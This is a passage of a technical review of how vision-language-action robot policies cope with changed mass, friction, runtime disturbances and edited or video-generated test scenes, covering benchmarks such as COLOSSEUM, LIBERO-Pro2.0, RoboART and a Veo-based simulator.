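| Same material, 25% larger in every direction | 5.7 N | 5 N | Slips |

Unlike the other properties in this group, size is visible in the camera image. Changing it also alters the dynamics, since an object 25% larger in every direction has almost twice the volume and mass.

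Pressing with about 6 N from each finger would hold the greasy object, but a soft object, such as a paper cup, may collapse under that force. Mass and friction determine the force needed to prevent slipping, while stiffness determines how hard the gripper can safely press. *ViTacPhys* (2026), which predicts these properties from vision and touch, describes the same trade-off. A policy that only opens and closes the gripper can't choose the force, but it can reduce the load on the grip by accelerating the object upwards more slowly. At a friction coefficient of 0.35, the example grip would hold the object in a slow lift but lose it if the arm accelerated upwards at more than about 2 m/s².

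How much friction matters depends on the task. A robot pushing a box of width w will tip it over if it pushes higher than w/(2μ), where μ is the friction coefficient. For a box six centimetres wide, that limit is six centimetres when μ is 0.5 and 12 centimetres when μ is 0.25. A push at eight centimetres therefore tips the box at the higher friction but slides it at the lower, so the low friction that ruins a grasp makes this push easier. *SIMPACT* (2025), which plans movements by combining a vision-language model with a physics simulation, reports that accurate physical estimates are crucial for pushing without toppling but matter less for stacking bowls.

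Researchers test hidden physical properties, such as mass and friction, far less often than visible ones. LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and VLA-Scope don't change mass or friction, and BridgeV2-★ leaves out both of the ★-Gen axes for hidden physical properties. The rotated arm commands in LIBERO-RIG change how the robot responds, not the object. So do the delays and disturbed actions in LIBERO-Pro2.0, which the next section covers.

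Tests that change an object's physical properties often change other things too. In one real-robot task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a robot folds a rope into a pretzel shape. The experimenters turned the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent, and also varied its starting layout.

### Mass and friction in COLOSSEUM

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, describe theirs as the first benchmark of this kind to alter physical properties. It predates the VLAs discussed above. It applies 14 kinds of change to 20 simulated tasks, with 25 rollouts for each task and change, after training on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. Two of the changes are physical:

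- In tasks where an object slides, the friction coefficient takes a value between 0.75 and 1.
- In tasks where the gripper has to move a load, the object's mass varies within a range specific to the task.

The benchmark also scales objects, by 0.75 to 1.25 for a basketball but only 0.95 to 1.05 in a hockey task.

Of the five policies, only PerAct and RVT, which build a 3D representation of the scene, performed the relevant tasks well enough for the tests of physical properties to be informative. RVT handled the changes better than PerAct. Changing colours and adding objects reduced both policies' performance the most, while the other changes, including the physical ones, reduced it less. Changes in size had little effect. On a real arm, a new object colour cut PerAct's successes by 82.6%, while its successes were slightly higher with a new object size.

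These results are weak evidence that physical changes are easy to handle. The friction values are all high, and even at the lowest, the grip in the example could hold 7.5 N. PerAct and RVT also predict only the gripper's next key position, so they have little control over how quickly it lifts.

Pumacay and colleagues treat all 14 changes as covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the right action for a given input doesn't. This description fits a new tablecloth, but a greasy mug is closer to the reverse, because it may need to be lifted differently even though the opening image is the same.

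### Heavier containers in LIBERO

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) is the most controlled test of how object mass affects VLAs. LIBERO gives every object the same density, a tenth that of water, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 grams. Xu gave containers the mass they would have when full, which raises the milk carton to 308.9 grams, and kept their shape and starting position the same. Six VLAs attempted 23 tasks, with 20 rollouts per task and condition.

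In 13 tasks the container is closed, so only the instruction can reveal the difference. Xu compared four versions of each:

| Version | Object in the instruction | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "the milk" | 31.7 g |
| Rephrased | "the carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Empty | "the empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Full | "the full carton of milk" | 308.9 g |

The success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, fell from 71% in the original version to 12% with full containers, and OpenVLA's fell from 81% to 49%. Most of that loss came from the wording, since both models did nearly as badly when the instruction changed but the mass didn't. For every model, the success rate with full containers was at most eight percentage points lower than with "empty" ones.

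In the other ten tasks the container is open, and Xu added visible coffee or soup, which made the containers 8 to 25 times as heavy as before. π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5 from 90% to 77%. These drops are larger, but these tasks have no version with visible contents and the original mass, so the unfamiliar look of a full container may explain some or all of the decline.

A tenfold increase in mass therefore had only a small effect where Xu could isolate it. The policies could have adapted to the heavier object, or they could have repeated their usual lift and been lucky that it was strong enough. Xu distinguished these by comparing the ten commands that follow the grasp. If d is the average difference between the commands of two rollouts, the measure is

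R = d(original, changed) / ½[d(original, original) + d(changed, changed)].

An R of 1 means that changing the mass altered the commands no more than rerunning the task did. For vertical movement, most values were between 0.97 and 1.07. People lift heavier things more slowly, but no policy showed a comparable adjustment to mass. SmolVLA lifted full containers more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction said "empty" or was only reworded. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted mugs and bowls faster when they were visibly full.

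The test measures only whether a policy anticipates weight. For the models that plan 50 actions at a time, Xu used only commands planned before the grasp, so the test couldn't show whether these models react once the arm starts to sag. A policy can also often succeed without adjusting for weight, because most of these objects, even when full, are light enough for the movement it already learned to work. Nothing in LIBERO's demonstrations trained it to move differently.

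Xu also tested whether the models represent mass at all by training a linear classifier on their internal activations to predict which of two objects is heavier. Using the activations for the object's name, the classifier was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method was about 80% accurate at predicting which object costs more. So the models hold some information about weight, though it is harder to extract than price, and nothing in the lifting commands suggests that the models use it.

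### Throwing objects of unknown weight

In a harder task, the usual movement may no longer be good enough. In *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm throws objects into containers beyond its reach. A heavier object makes the arm lag behind its commands, which can alter the throw even though mass makes no difference to where an object lands in ideal flight. Low friction lets the object slip in the gripper before release. The benchmark varies each object's mass by a factor of 0.5 to 2, its friction by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and its centre of mass by up to 15 millimetres in each direction, all independently of its appearance.

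The researchers fine-tuned three VLAs separately on each of nine tasks and ran 50 rollouts per task. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.9% of its rollouts, DynamicVLA in 0.2%, and ForceVLA, which also reads a wrist force sensor, in 2.4%. Only about 21% of attempts included a successful grasp, so most ended before physics could matter much. Of the attempts with a successful grasp, 5.6% led to a successful throw.

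Vo and colleagues call the second problem "physical blindness". Their best evidence is that success roughly doubled when they gave the policies each object's true physical properties. They report this for the simplest task, throwing evenly weighted objects at a single fixed target, where policies without this information succeeded in 0% to 10% of rollouts. Even with the information, most attempts must still have failed for other reasons.

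Setting the benchmark's diversity to zero helped more, raising ForceVLA's average success with a single fixed target from 3.3% to 35.3%. The full benchmark varies cameras, lighting, object positions and grasps as well as physical properties, so this gain can't be credited to removing the physical variation alone.

PhyDEX's training demonstrations contain the same random variation in mass and friction as its benchmark, so a heavy carton is not out-of-distribution. It is difficult because the policy can't tell from the image which carton is heavy. The simulated training data in *DynamicVLA* (2026) cover friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, so friction within that range is not out-of-distribution either. The slippery object in the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.25, would fall outside it.

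## Changes before and during a task in LIBERO-Pro2.0

A full carton is heavy from the start of a task, though its weight may not affect a policy until the arm lifts it. Other changes happen during the task, as when someone moves the plate while the robot is carrying a bowl towards it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an October 2026 suite, has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot moves, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin during the task. None of them alters mass or friction, so the suite doesn't cover cases like the full carton.

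### How a runtime shift begins

A static shift uses the suite's general formula from the first section, D′ = φ(D; η). Its settings η, such as how far the plate moves, stay fixed for the whole rollout.

A runtime shift also depends on what has happened so far. A trigger function g(τ₀:ₜ) uses the record of states and actions up to time t, τ₀:ₜ, to determine when the change begins, while η sets its size and duration. For example, the destination moves after the robot has grasped the object and before it puts the object down. Slow and fast policies therefore meet the change at the same stage of the task, even though they reach it at different times. Some changes last until the end of the rollout, while others, such as a camera dropout, are brief.

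The simulator imposes some events directly. For a dropped object, it places the object within the arm's reach without simulating the fall. For a failed grasp, it holds the gripper open on the first attempt until the hand has backed away by about seven centimetres or the time window ends.

### Building and checking 1,648 variants

LIBERO-Pro2.0 builds on the 40 tasks in the four standard LIBERO suites. Two randomly chosen tasks per suite are for evaluation, and the other 32 are for training. Applying the 42 shifts and discarding combinations that made no sense left 335 variants for evaluation and 1,313 for training. LIBERO-Pro2.0 also has 30 successful examples of each training variant, collected from π0.5, human operators and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model.

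In each of the six review rounds, π0.5 attempted every variant twice, and the researchers watched the videos. This came to 19,776 videos, or more than 82 hours of footage. They checked that each change appeared as intended, that objects didn't overlap and that the robot had a feasible path. They also searched the execution logs for timing faults, which are hard to see on video.

π0.5 failed every attempt under some shifts, so its results can't show whether the tasks were still possible. Later results suggest they were, because for every single shift in every suite, at least one of the 17 tested policies succeeded in 40% or more of its rollouts.

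Each suite has only two evaluation tasks, so one task can determine half of a suite's score. When an object blocked the destination in LIBERO-Goal, eight policies scored exactly 50.0%, most likely because they always succeeded at one task and never at the other.

### Success by category

The suite sorts its shifts into six categories. The table gives the average success rate of all 17 policies for each category, calculated from the published category scores. The policies' average nominal success rate was 89%.

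| Category | Static shifts | Success | Runtime shifts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Positions, height, size and shape of task objects; obstacles | 45% | Target or destination moves; obstacle appears | 43% |
| Environment | Clutter, lookalikes, colours, a replacement object | 74% | Camera moves or drops out; lighting changes | 63% |
| Observation | Camera position, lens, image noise | 47% | Frozen or late images; arm and gripper out of step | 78% |
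| Execution | One timing fault | 10% | Repeated or outdated commands; brief takeover of the arm | 79% |
| Robot | Starting posture, calibration error | 70% | Failed grasp, dropped object, displaced arm | 58% |
| Language | Reworded instruction | 87% | Instruction restated partway through | 89% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Moving the camera counts as an observation shift if it happens before the task, but as an environment shift if it happens during the task. The static execution category contains only one shift, S20, so its 10% reflects one kind of timing fault.

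Average success rates for individual policies ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts and from 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime shifts. A policy's nominal success rate was a poor predictor of how far that rate would fall under shifts. Five policies had nominal rates between 97.1% and 98.5%, but their rates fell by 26 to 42 points under static shifts. Fast-WAM fell the most, from 97.8% to 55.9%, which was lower than GR00T N1.7 (90.4% nominal, 60.0% shifted). Much of Fast-WAM's drop came from degraded images. With compression, noise or blur, it succeeded in about 10% of rollouts, compared with 92% for π0.5.

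The order of the policies changed less than these examples suggest. Across all 17 policies, the rank correlation between nominal and shifted success is about 0.77 for static shifts and 0.93 for runtime shifts, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlations are high partly because OpenVLA and π0 came last on every measure. π0's nominal rate of 63.8% is odd, since Cui and colleagues measured 91.9% for π0 on the full LIBERO suites. Nominal rank therefore helps predict average success under these shifts, but not which policy will collapse under which change.

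LingBot-VA, a world-action model, had the highest average success rate on runtime shifts, at 81.8%, but that average depends heavily on two of them. It succeeded in 97% of rollouts when something blocked the destination and 93% when an obstacle appeared on the path, while no other policy exceeded 35% on either. Without those two shifts, MolmoAct2, a VLA, would lead with about 83% to LingBot-VA's 80%. LingBot-VA may plan around obstacles better, but the results don't rule out a difference in how its tests were run. After a dropped object, it succeeded in only about 1% of rollouts, compared with 66% for π0.5.

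### The same change before and during the task

Seven of the static shifts have a close runtime counterpart. The table averages the four suites for two policies.

| Change | π0.5, before | π0.5, during | LingBot-VA, before | LingBot-VA, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved or turned | 73.3% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 52.5% |
| Destination moved or turned | 64.2% | 77.9% | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| Path obstructed | 17.5% | 22.1% | 88.7% | 92.5% |
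| Target hidden from a camera | 76.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Camera moved | 0.0% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| Arm's posture changed | 79.2% | 78.3% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Instruction reworded | 93.3% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

A temporary change can be easier simply because it affects less of the rollout. For example, the static version of the hidden target blocks the view throughout, while the runtime version blocks it only for a while. Moving the target during the task can be harder than moving it beforehand, because the arm may already be heading for the old position.

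When the destination moved during the task, π0.5 did better and LingBot-VA did much worse. LingBot-VA's use of its own predictions may be one reason. Its developers' paper, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that an early version tended to continue its predicted video and make little use of the latest camera images. The developers added a step that updates the prediction from real observations, but some of that tendency may remain, which would also be consistent with the failures after a dropped object.

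The researchers set the size and direction of each change separately for each task. A destination may therefore move further in one version of a pair than in the other, so the pairs aren't controlled comparisons.

### Why one timing fault stops most policies

The suite's appendix defines S20 as a fixed delay or a change to the control rate, how often the policy replans, or how many planned actions the robot executes. The scene looks normal throughout. Under S20, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of rollouts or fewer, and nine of those never succeeded. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7% of rollouts.

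*LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives no reason for the two exceptions. X-VLA may be an exception because of the form of its commands. It outputs absolute target positions, whereas GR00T N1.7 uses relative commands on LIBERO, as *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) describes. π0.5's LIBERO commands are also relative, such as "move 2 cm to the right", and the controller limits each to 5 cm per direction, according to *PhaseLoRA* (2026).

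A small example shows why a delay affects them differently. Suppose the gripper must move 10 cm, and at each step the policy sees where the gripper was one step earlier. A relative policy that always commands the whole remaining distance behaves as follows.

| Step | Position the policy sees | Relative command | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | +10 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | 0 cm | +10 cm | 20 cm |
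| 3 | 10 cm | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| 4 | 20 cm | −10 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 | 20 cm | −10 cm | 0 cm |

The gripper keeps swinging past the target. A policy that instead commands an absolute position, "go to 10 cm", every time reaches the target at step 1 and stays there. Real policies make smaller movements and output several at once, but outdated relative commands can still add up and move the gripper past the target.

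Calibration tests support this account for X-VLA. When Cui and colleagues rotated the arm's commands by up to 25°, X-VLA averaged 96.8%, compared with 97.6% under nominal conditions, while every other policy's score fell far more. They suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error.

Their control-rate tests suggest that S20 is not simply a slower control rate. LIBERO policies normally issue 20 commands a second. At five commands a second, X-VLA failed every rollout in three suites and succeeded in 22% in the fourth. LingBot-VA failed every rollout in LIBERO-10, the only suite they tested it on, while π0.5 still succeeded in 32% to 64% depending on the suite. If S20 only slowed the control rate, one would expect X-VLA and LingBot-VA to be among the worst policies under S20, not the best.

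The two results may be compatible. At the normal rate, the arm completes about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At five commands a second, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots. In one recorded sequence of eight OpenVLA-OFT commands, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Absolute targets should prevent this overshoot. But Cui and colleagues kept the total simulated time the same, so there were only a quarter as many steps. A policy that outputs closely spaced targets would then cover roughly a quarter of its usual path before time ran out. S20 might use a different setting, such as a delay, or leave enough steps to finish.

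LingBot-VA's results are harder to explain. Li and colleagues pretrained it partly on hand positions, but with commands rotated by 25°, its LIBERO version succeeded in 30.4% of LIBERO-10 rollouts, compared with 96.4% for X-VLA. A likelier explanation is that it was trained on action sequences of varying length and designed to plan the next actions while the arm is still executing the previous ones, so a delay or a different execution window may disturb it less.

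Other work also suggests that tolerance for delay depends on how a system joins old and new plans. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares several ways for the small model SmolVLA to plan while the robot moves. On LIBERO, the ranking of the methods almost reversed as the delay grew.

Absolute targets don't protect a policy from every execution fault. When a runtime shift briefly overrode the policy's control of the arm, X-VLA succeeded in only 26% of rollouts, compared with 93% for π0.5.

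### Live and frozen images

A policy might fail after a runtime shift because it doesn't use the new images or because it uses them badly. To study this, the researchers froze the camera images just before the event for one-eighth of the planning steps that the policy normally needs. They did the same in unshifted rollouts and calculated

G = (S₁,live − S₁,freeze) − (S₀,live − S₀,freeze),

where S is the success rate, 1 means that the shift occurred and 0 that it didn't. A positive G means that fresh images help more after the shift than they do normally.

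After an object was dropped, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of rollouts with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones. In unshifted rollouts, the rates were 93.3% and 88.1%. Live images therefore raised success by 45.9 points after a drop and by 5.2 points in unshifted rollouts. The difference between these gains, G, is +40.7 points, which is good evidence that π0.5 uses new images to find the object again.

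Most values of G were negative, with averages from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. These averages are easy to misread because a policy that nearly always fails with live images can hardly show a large benefit from them. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of rollouts with live images and none with frozen ones, a difference of 5.4 points. In unshifted rollouts, it succeeded in 97.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 51.5 points. G is therefore 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1, which mostly reflects the low success rate with live images when the target moved.

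The separate success rates are more informative. When an obstacle appeared on the path, freezing the images raised success for four of the five policies:

| Policy | Live images | Frozen images |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| π0.5 | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 18.3% | 36.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 13.9% | 25.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8% | 13.8% |

These policies apparently did react to the obstacle, but in a way that made things worse. Seeing an unfamiliar object may have disrupted a movement that would otherwise have missed it, much as matte panels disrupted policies in the mirror tests. Freezing also helped π0.5 when a camera moved (38.8% against 16.3%) or dropped out (83.8% against 65.8%). This is less surprising, since an old but valid image can be more useful than a faulty one.

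### How often the robot looks again

Policies that output chunks of actions may also respond late because they take in new images only between chunks. The researchers kept each policy's chunk length H the same and varied K, the number of actions executed before the policy takes in new images. For π0.5, H was 10 and K was 10, 5, 3 or 1. The tests used five shifts that require a new plan, including a moved target, an obstacle and a dropped object.

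Having the robots observe the scene more often hardly improved average success. It was 21.6% when they executed each chunk of actions in full before observing again, 24.1% when they executed half and 19.2% when they executed an eighth. Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy did better with shorter intervals between observations, while Anchor-Align did better with longer ones.

Cui and colleagues got a very different result with their slower control rate. OpenVLA-OFT normally executes eight actions between observations, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 commands a second but 1.6 seconds at five. At the slower rate, it kept only 10% of its nominal success. Allowing four times as long to finish the task raised this to 21%, and restoring the 0.4-second interval between observations raised it to 80%. For π0.5, the corresponding figures were 50%, 80% and 89%.

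In those tests, the objects stayed in place and only the arm responded differently, so once new images showed the error, the policy could correct it with a movement it had already learned. A moved target or a blocked path may require a movement the policy never learned, and giving it new images more often doesn't solve that.

### Holding, retrying and resetting

The next experiment added three responses to a runtime shift. "Hold" pauses the robot, "retry" replays actions recorded in an unshifted rollout, and "reset" returns the arm to its position before the event. The table compares them with simply continuing.

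| Policy | Continue | Hold | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |

The detailed results cast doubt on the apparent success of holding. Each policy scored about the same after a pause whatever the event was, from 96.3% to 99.4% for Cosmos Policy and from 89.4% to 97.9% for π0.5. For four of the policies, these rates are close to nominal success. A pause could let a temporary camera fault pass, but it can't move an object back. Yet with a moved target, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts after holding, compared with 73.3% when the target was in a new place from the start. The pause may have outlasted or cancelled the change in these tests.

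OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with holding, about 49%, is also nearly the same for every event and close to its rate in unshifted rollouts with briefly frozen images. This suggests that the interruption itself harms OpenVLA-OFT, whatever else has changed.

The averages for retrying combine two opposite results. Replayed actions don't depend on the camera, so π0.5's success was around 99% after camera and lighting faults. It was 0% after a moved target or a dropped object, because the recorded movement went to the old place. Retrying therefore works only if the scene still matches the recording, and a robot in a new kitchen would have no such recording. Resetting helped most when the event had displaced the arm, because it directly undoes the shift, and it raised π0.5's success from 78.3% to 96.3%.

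### When two shifts occur together

LIBERO-Pro2.0 also tests 20 combinations of two or three shifts and compares each result with the policy's success under the hardest of those shifts alone. Success under a combination can fall below that level even if the shifts don't interact, because there are more ways to fail. A better baseline is the product of the separate success rates, as in the earlier LIBERO-Plus example. The table compares π0.5's results with this baseline.

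| Combination | Separate success rates | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded image + reworded instruction | 91.7%, 93.3% | 86% | 86.3% |
| Resized object + new table texture | 80.8%, 94.2% | 76% | 80.8% |
| Lookalike object + target moves during task | 87.9%, 50.4% | 44% | 56.3% |
| Altered fit and position (S09) + new colour (S13) | 70.0%, 92.5% | 65% | 12.5% |
| Altered fit and position (S09) + arm and gripper out of step | 70.0%, 83.8% | 59% | 12.1% |
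| Dropped object + instruction restated | 66.2%, 94.2% | 62% | 17.5% |
| Blocked destination + displaced arm | 22.1%, 78.3% | 17% | 73.8% |

The product is only a rough guide because the same tasks may be difficult under both shifts. This overlap could explain why π0.5 did somewhat better than expected in the third row, but not the larger differences below it.

S09 changes an object or container so that they fit together differently, and changes where they meet. S13 changes an object's colour or surface appearance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents their combination as evidence that a policy can handle two shifts separately but fail when they occur together. Cosmos Policy, for example, succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts with S09 and 99.2% with S13, so it would be expected to succeed in about 87% with both if the shifts acted independently. But all five policies fell to almost the same success rate under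 the combination: 12.5%, 12.5%, 10.0%, 9.2% and 12.9%.

A score of 12.5% is exactly one of the eight evaluation tasks. This could mean that one task remained solvable while something in the construction of the other seven made them impossible. Every policy also scored between 10% and 13% on two other combinations containing S09. The published results don't break the combinations down by task, so this explanation is only a suspicion.

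There is also no evidence that the combined tasks are solvable. The six rounds of review covered the 1,648 single-shift variants, and the researchers report no such check for the combinations. Cui and colleagues were more careful with their hardware shifts. For each condition, they showed that success was possible, either by a scripted controller that knew the fault or, when that failed, by at least one of the tested policies. Neither kind of evidence exists for the seven tasks that may be failing here.

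Other combinations also gave suspicious results. Restating the instruction alone barely affects π0.5, but adding it to a dropped object cut success from 66.2% to 17.5%. Displacing the arm raised π0.5's success with a blocked destination from 22.1% to 73.8%, and the other four policies also improved. One event may have changed when the other began or prevented it from happening. The LIBERO-Plus result for a moved camera and a new background remains more credible evidence that shifts can interact.

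### What fine-tuning transferred

To see whether policies can learn to handle these changes, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on five pairs of static and runtime shifts. The training data combined 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations with 800 shifted ones, ten for each of eight training tasks under each of the ten shifts. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the eight evaluation tasks.

| Shift, static and runtime versions combined | π0.5 | After fine-tuning |
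|---|---|---|
| Target position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Path obstacle | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot state | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

About 15 of the 22 points of average improvement came from obstacles alone. This gain is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that π0.5 could learn a way round an obstacle and use it in other tasks. However, the evaluation tasks weren't new to the policy, because the ordinary demonstrations included all 40 LIBERO tasks. Only the altered versions of the evaluation tasks were missing from this fine-tuning. The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary demonstrations.

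Camera calibration remained the weak point. Even after fine-tuning, π0.5 scored 20.8%, below OpenVLA-OFT (26.9%) and Cosmos Policy (57.1%), neither of which had this extra training. One reason may be that only 160 of the added demonstrations had altered cameras. Another may be that a policy must learn a new relation between image and movement for each camera position, whereas a detour around one obstacle may resemble a detour around another.

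More camera data doesn't necessarily solve this either. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data did well in that suite's camera tests but succeeded in only about 10% of rollouts under LIBERO-Pro2.0's static camera shift. Under the same shift, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 15% of rollouts with its wrist camera and the version without one succeeded in 65%, whereas in LIBERO-Plus the version with the wrist camera did better. This suggests that the new shift often disturbs the wrist camera, which the LIBERO-Plus training data left in place.

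## Test scenes made by image editing and video models

Checking the LIBERO-Pro2.0 variants took nearly 20,000 rollouts, which is practical only in a simulator. With a real robot, someone has to arrange each altered scene, put the objects back after every attempt and stop the arm if it is about to hit something. Running three policies five times each per condition on BridgeV2-★ took 885 attempts. Fifty runs each would have taken 8,850, or about 150 hours at one minute per attempt. Some scenes are also too dangerous to set up, such as a person's hand next to the object the robot must grab. Simulators avoid these problems, but making one look enough like a particular real scene can take months.

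Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried two alternatives that start from photographs of the real scene. The first uses edited photographs to predict how often a policy will succeed, and the second runs the policy inside a video model.

### Predicting success from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe a program called RoboART that looks for a policy's weak points without running the robot in any altered scene. (Red teaming means searching a system for weaknesses on purpose.) RoboART starts with camera images from the beginning of ordinary attempts. For each condition, it then goes through four steps:

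1. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, makes four altered versions of each image from a written instruction, such as "add a person close to the table".
2. A vision-language model chooses the version that best fits the instruction, or discards the image if none does.
3. The policy's own network turns the edited image into an embedding, and RoboART measures how far this is from the embeddings of familiar images.
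4. If the distance exceeds a threshold τ, the image counts as anomalous. The predicted success rate is the share of images that are not anomalous.

The distance s(o) is the average of 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) over the k most similar training images oᵢ, where φ is the embedding and k is 5 for one policy and 10 for the other. Because φ comes from the policy under test, the same edit can be anomalous for one policy but not for another.

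The researchers choose τ so that the predicted success rate for unedited images matches the policy's actual rate. If the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal attempts and there are 100 unedited images, τ is the 66th-smallest distance, which leaves 34 images above it. If 90 of 100 images exceed τ after an edit that changes the table's height, the predicted success rate is 10%.

This conformal threshold is unusual because it is set to flag about a third of ordinary scenes. The flagged scenes may not be the ones in which the policy fails, since the method only matches the number of flagged scenes to the number of failures. It also seems better suited to a mediocre policy than to an excellent one. With a nominal success rate of 98%, τ would be the 99th-smallest of 100 distances, so the predictions would depend on one or two odd images.

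Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on a real arm that had to grasp a chosen object. The two policies were diffusion policies, not VLAs, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink table. Each succeeded in about 65% of attempts under nominal conditions. The twelve altered conditions were red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue table; one of four added objects (two bins, a laptop and a candle); a person standing nearby; and a different table height. To check RoboART's predictions, the researchers ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, more than 500 real attempts in total.

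They also fed RoboART's detector real images of the altered scenes, to see how well it works without the image editor.

| Policy | Images | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with a motion planner | Edited | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Diffusion with a motion planner | Real | 0.6 | 20 points |
| Diffusion only | Edited | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Diffusion only | Real | 0.8 | 21 points |

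RoboART correctly predicted that the first policy would tolerate a person or extra objects but not a new table height, which cut its success rate from about 65% to 10%. An average error of 10 points is about as small as this experiment could have shown, because with 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate is off by about nine points on average through chance alone. Majumdar and colleagues also describe the 19-point error as roughly within the noise, but it is about twice as large.

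Real images didn't give better predictions than edited ones, although those results are noisier because they used only about 20 images per condition instead of 100. Faulty edits are therefore probably not the main source of error. The assumption that unfamiliar scenes cause failure is a more likely source, since a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene.

The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst: blue lighting, a blue table and the new table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often with the other lighting and table colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. These multiples look large partly because the starting rates were low (a sevenfold gain is possible only from a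 rate below about 14%). The researchers compared the policy with its original version, not with one given the same amount of new data from other conditions. The results therefore show that the new data helped, but not how much of the benefit came from using RoboART to choose the conditions.

### Running a policy inside a video model

An opening image can't show whether the arm will go to the wrong object or knock something over. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, December 2025) describes a way to simulate whole attempts. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a Google DeepMind video model, on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera images and a series of commanded robot poses and generates the images that should follow. The policy receives these images and outputs its next movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People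 then watch the video and mark the attempt a success or failure.

To create an unfamiliar scene, the team edits the overhead image with the image model Nano Banana. For example, the team adds a pink brush to a scene with a banana and a bowl, and changes the instruction from "put banana in bowl" to "put pink brush in bowl". A second version of Veo 2 then generates matching images for the other three cameras. This addresses a weakness of RoboART, which edits each camera's image separately, so an added bin can have a different shape in each view.

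The team tested four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth on the table;
- a small soft toy, 8 to 10 cm in size, as a distractor;
- a large soft toy, 25 to 30 cm in size, as a distractor;
- an unfamiliar object that the robot has to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. In total, they ran more than 1,600 real-world attempts on five tasks, testing eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in familiar scenes and five of those versions in altered ones.

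In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight policies accurately, though its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For the best policy, it predicted that distractors would do the least harm and a new object the most, with a new background in between, and the results of real attempts were broadly similar. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

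The team also reports a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. This is the average, across conditions, of the largest difference in real success rate between a condition and any other that the prediction ranks on the wrong side of it. A perfect ranking scores 0. If the prediction swapped only one pair of the four conditions, a score of 0.06 would mean that their real success rates differed by 12 points (2 × 0.12 / 4), a fairly small mistake for someone deciding which weakness to fix first.

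The video model also compared policies well when the change was a new background or a distractor. With new objects, all the policies had low success rates, which made them harder to tell apart. The videos suggested that many of these failures happened because the policy went for a familiar object instead of the new one, as policies in MESA often did. For example, a policy told to pick up the pink brush went for the banana.

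Generated scenes also let the team look for dangerous behaviour. In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team recreated both scenes with props. These are only examples, so they don't show how often such predictions are false alarms.

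### Grasps that succeed only in the video

A video model has to predict how objects respond to the robot as well as how the scene looks. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video models predict the responses. It recorded real attempts, gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, and compared the generated video with the real one. In one example, the real gripper closes without catching a piece of fruit, but in the generated video it picks the fruit up.

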